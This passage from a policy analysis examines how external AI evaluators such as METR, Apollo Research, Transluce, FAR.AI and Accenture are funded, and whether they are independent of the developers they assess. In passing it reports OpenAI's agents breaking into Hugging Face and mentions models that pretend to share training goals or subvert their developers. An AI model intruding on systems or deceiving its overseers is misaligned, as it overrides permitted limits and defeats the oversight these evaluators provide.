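When FTX collapsed in 2022, AI safety charities lost grants that Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation had promised, and some gave back money they had already received. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, said it would return $1.25 million. Other donors helped fill the gaps, but a larger loss could be harder to replace now because many of the field's donors have wealth tied to the same few AI companies.

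After a crash, developers would probably pay less and hire fewer people, which would make it easier for evaluators to hire. METR's remaining money would go further, and an evaluator with savings could hire researchers it could not afford before.

### Which policies would soften the fall

METR's rules protect it from the most direct losses, since it has no fees from AI companies or donations from their staff to lose. Some of its funders, such as Pew and the British government, don't rely mainly on AI wealth, but others are more exposed. An early Anthropic investor backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR's individual donors include people from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought some of FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024.

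FAR.AI's 10% cap limits how much it could lose in developer contracts, but the cap doesn't cover foundations. FAR.AI's announcement names five principal supporters, whose money is less varied than it looks. Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund all have ties to AI wealth. The fifth, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. An organization that wants protection from an AI crash therefore needs to consider where its funders' money comes from as well as how many funders it has.

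Epoch AI holds AI stocks, which add to its exposure. If they crashed, its savings would shrink just as Coefficient Giving, its largest donor by far, might have less to give. Transluce holds no such shares, so its savings are safer, though its income is more exposed. A nonprofit that receives shares as a gift can get much the same protection by selling them at once and keeping the proceeds in cash or bonds.

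Donors could help by paying early. A donor whose finances worsen may be unable to pay the later years of a five-year pledge, but money the nonprofit already has in the bank is safe from a later crash. The safest way to pay early is to fund an endowment invested mostly outside AI. At a 4% annual withdrawal rate, $250 million would give an evaluator $10 million a year, more than METR spent in 2024. That is about 0.6% of one year's giving under Berger's projection. METR could not accept an endowment from current Anthropic or OpenAI employees, but a foundation could set one up before anyone knows whether the high valuations will last.

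## Which evaluators companies and governments accept as independent

Even a well-funded evaluator needs developers to give it access and other people to believe its reports. Since September 2026, evaluators, developers and regulators have published criteria for who should do evaluations. These criteria differ in which ties to developers they allow, so an evaluator can meet one set and not another.

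### The open letter leaves room for fees

The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18 include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of Transluce, FAR.AI and SaferAI and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, all in a personal capacity. Some evaluators were therefore helping to set the conditions for their own work.

The letter sets three minimum conditions on an evaluator's ties to frontier AI companies. The companies must not own or govern the evaluator, they must not have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment or other reward may depend on its findings. The word "other" means the second condition doesn't rule out a fee for the evaluation itself. The signatories also want funding that an evaluator can count on after an unflattering report, which makes most sense if they expected developers to supply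 some of it.

METR easily qualifies as independent, since no developer owns it and it takes no fees. The only possible problem is the free tokens it receives from developers. They would not be a problem if a developer provided them regardless of what METR found. If the developer withdrew them after a harsh report, they would look like a reward for mild reports, but METR could not know in advance whether that would happen.

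Apollo Research already bans contingent payment, and none of its named investors is a frontier developer, so it can charge OpenAI for an evaluation and still meet the letter's conditions. But selling OpenAI a large subscription to Watcher, Apollo's monitoring product, would probably count as other significant business. Apollo could clear up whether it has such business by publishing which developers, if any, buy Watcher.

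Whether FAR.AI counts as independent depends on what "significant" means. Its 10% cap would have allowed about $2.4 million from developers in 2024, possibly all from one client. That sum would be minor for OpenAI but important to FAR.AI. Significance should be measured by what the money means to the evaluator, because the condition exists to protect the evaluator's judgment. By that standard, a FAR.AI team embedded at a company that also bought a lot of FAR.AI's advice would not count as independent.

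Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot it agreed to in November, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. People at Anthropic and Google DeepMind use Transluce's software. The letter's condition covers business with any frontier company, so large sales to either would break it even while Transluce was assessing OpenAI. The donations Transluce receives from developers' staff would not break the condition, but Transluce would have to disclose and mitigate any conflict they created.

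All four organizations could therefore meet the financial conditions. Developers have had more trouble meeting the conditions that apply to them. The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own highly privileged staff, and they would limit redactions to a few purposes, such as protecting intellectual property or public safety. In its pilot, Transluce must get OpenAI's approval for each embedded staff member and for any further access, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may also request redactions of any non-public information.

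Transluce's chief executive signed the letter eight weeks before Transluce announced these terms. Transluce was probably still right to accept them, since the alternative may have been no access at all. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is presumably in keeping with the letter's aims.

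### Who pays Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's October update lists expertise and independence among what an evaluator needs. Expertise includes knowing how tests can mislead, for example when a model pretends to share the goals of its training. To be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. They can therefore accept a fee as long as they could manage without it.

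Anthropic named METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as its evaluators. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. The table also includes the two organizations in OpenAI's program that earlier sections compared with METR. Both are or were nonprofits.

| Evaluator | Developer | Who pays for the work | Other support or business |
|---|---|---|---|
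| METR | Anthropic and OpenAI | METR's donors | Free tokens; equipment and workspace at Anthropic |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Unclear; SecureBio charges some companies and not others | Unclear |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture is a major customer of Anthropic |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Transluce's own funders | Computing, devices and workspace |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unclear; Apollo generally asks for a market-rate fee | Sells a monitoring product |

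SecureBio discloses in each report whether it received funding, so its reports on Anthropic should settle the question.

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on September 18, the day the open letter came out. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards.

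Accenture does not need Anthropic's money. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's nearly $70 billion in revenue for the 2025 financial year. That $200 million would be about 15 times METR's revenue in 2024. On a strict test of financial dependence, Accenture therefore does better than most nonprofits would if they charged.

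Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the bigger problem, because an evaluator too large to need a developer's fee can still have a lot to lose from a harsh finding. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, and a report that Claude was unsafe could frighten some of those clients. It almost certainly fails the letter's condition on other significant business.

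Stanciuc writes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but is paying the evaluator directly because neither exists yet. This is a fair reason to pay an evaluator for now, but it does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm that was already a large customer.

METR's independence is also limited, for reasons that have little to do with money. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's six embedded staff could publish their conclusions without Anthropic being able to veto them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require some redactions. Anthropic used that right heavily on the METR report that followed in November.

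### What OpenAI and Apollo each ask for

In September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, highlights the principle that companies should get time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is standard practice for security flaws, because attackers could exploit a flaw that is published before it is fixed. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a company broke a safety promise, because the company could use the time to prepare a more favorable account.

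Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published eight days later, proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. It warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. Apollo's design makes it harder for the company to redefine afterwards what was being tested, while OpenAI's principle gives the company time to respond.

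Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

The limits on talking to staff are tighter. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If an employee outside the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. An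 employee with a complaint may still keep quiet if the company will know about the meeting.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its pilot assessors, and its protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. But the four have different jobs. METR can set its own priorities when it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A sale would have meant that Goodfire failed the open letter's ownership condition.

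OpenAI also screens Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest. It has a legitimate interest in keeping out someone who plans to join a rival. But a company is a poor judge of its own assessors' conflicts, because it has more reason to worry about assessors who are biased against it than about those biased in its favor.

### Doubts in Washington and the case for commercial firms

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* on September 18 that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. These critics singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism and to the companies they would oversee. One was a lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident whose husband had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

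METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that the husband joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing addresses part of the complaint, but the lack of lab funding doesn't, because the critics were talking about friends, spouses and shared beliefs. People in the field gave Curi the usual reply that the AI research community is small.

The White House preferred to let the industry find ways to police itself and did not propose a public inspector. One official told Curi that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability" to slow down their models. Companies later signed a White House accord in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presents its pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord. Developers have still chosen METR despite the officials' doubts.

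Commercial firms are one alternative. Curi mentions Booz Allen, a defense and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues like how often models write vulnerable code. A large contractor has few social ties to AI safety circles and can assign many more people to a job. It probably also has better security. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later systematically probed its systems.

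But commercial firms also have clients to please. Booz Allen gets nearly all its revenue from the US government, so it would be less exposed to pressure from OpenAI than from the officials who award its contracts. Accenture has the opposite problem, because the developer pays it and it sells services built on the developer's product. Officials who distrust METR because of its friendships should question Accenture's independence at least as much.

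Supporters of a commercial market think it would also attract new people. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that the FRONTIER Act, a bill to create independent oversight of developers, would make verification a field of its own, with engineers, auditors and eventually insurers. Having more evaluators would make it easier to find one without ties to a particular company, but also easier for a developer to find a lenient one, unless someone else chose the evaluator.

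### Public rules in Illinois and Europe

Illinois's audit law, SB 315, requires large developers to commission a new audit every year from 2028. Auditors normally charge for this work, but METR won't accept the payment. If METR did the audits for free, FAR.AI's objection to subsidizing private companies would apply.

If METR audited four developers a year at $1 million each, the total would be almost half of what it spent in 2024, but only about a sixth of the $24 million a year that its recent commitments might provide. METR might reasonably decide to leave routine audits to firms that charge and concentrate on risks that the law doesn't require anyone to examine. Evaluators who refuse developers' money would then have little part in Illinois's audits, and the auditors' independence would depend more on the standard set by the law.

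The European AI Office is developing a scoring system for evaluators. At a workshop in July 2026, it presented proposed criteria to experts from 19 organizations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence." It also reports that workshop participants suggested changes to how the office would score financial and management independence. The office calls its views provisional.

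Unlike a simple pass mark, a score can distinguish between an evaluator that gets 5% of its income from a developer and one that gets 60%. But a score needs weights, which will be hard to agree on. METR would presumably score well on financial influence. It might score worse on operational influence, because its embedded staff use a developer's equipment and offices and can't work without the developer's permission. The same is true of any embedded evaluator, so a strict reading of operational influence would disqualify all of them.

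Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent external evaluations, but only if they can find qualified evaluators. A strict standard of independence could therefore mean fewer outside evaluations at first.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposals. Its authors include staff of AVERI, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Epoch AI and SaferAI, though not all of them endorse every claim. The paper recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit and that everyone else on the team disclose theirs. It argues that a complete ban would exclude too many experts and that former employees of a private company often can't sell their shares quickly.

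The paper also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor but not lead the audit. This would be clearer than METR's "reasonable person" test and would still use the employee's knowledge. The paper concedes that a lead auditor could act as a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work, and suggests requiring lead auditors to sign their findings.

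Auditors should avoid depending on any one client for a material share of their revenue. Other industries often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. Those limits may be too low for AI because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from five developers would get 20% of its revenue from each.

For nonprofits, it also matters whether a developer's payments are compared with earned income or total revenue. FAR.AI earned $429,091 in 2024 out of total revenue of $24.3 million. A developer that paid it $100,000 would have supplied 23% of its earned income but only 0.4% of its total revenue. The share of total revenue is a better guide to the pressure on FAR.AI, since donations would keep it open if the client left. A regulator that copied the rule from accounting and counted only fees would overstate that pressure.

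Even an auditor on a fixed fee hopes for more work, so Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers in high-stakes industries, and funds managed by a regulator. They most favor insurers and regulators, but don't recommend a particular model because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit. But it cares only about losses it has to cover. If an AI disaster cost $500 billion and the policy paid out at most $1 billion, the insurer would have little reason to pay for auditing the risk of the other $499 billion in losses. Two of the paper's authors work at the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that funds AVERI and could gain from a larger role for insurers.

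The paper, published in January, called for progress before the end of 2026 on alternatives to payment by developers. In September, Anthropic was still paying Accenture directly because there was no other system, though developers now publicly concede that someone else should pay.

### Who trusts METR more for refusing the money

Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have chosen METR mainly for its expertise, not because it refuses fees. Anthropic also chose Accenture, which it pays, and OpenAI also chose Apollo, which generally charges. METR's refusal still makes its reports more useful to both companies, because they can point to an evaluator they didn't pay.

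The same goes for legislators and regulators. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on AI agent incidents, but Apollo's chief executive testified there too. The European AI Office pays METR for technical help and also uses evaluations from FAR.AI, which charges developers.

METR has been most persuasive with people who already worry about AI. Its November report on Anthropic alarmed many of them, and NPR reported that some called for new regulation. They trusted METR's conclusions even though they could not see most of the evidence, and an evaluator in METR's position needs that trust. It probably helped that Anthropic had not paid for the report, but METR's record and the unwelcome conclusion may have mattered more.

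METR's refusal to charge developers has done little to persuade its critics. Bak-Coleman objects to its funders, Gyges to its social ties and lack of authority, and skeptics in Washington to the people and groups it associates with. A stricter ban on fees would not satisfy any of them. But they would probably become harsher if METR started charging, so the policy may do more to protect the trust METR already has than to win more. The policy could become a formal advantage if the AI Office weights financial independence heavily in its scores, because METR would then outrank evaluators that charge.
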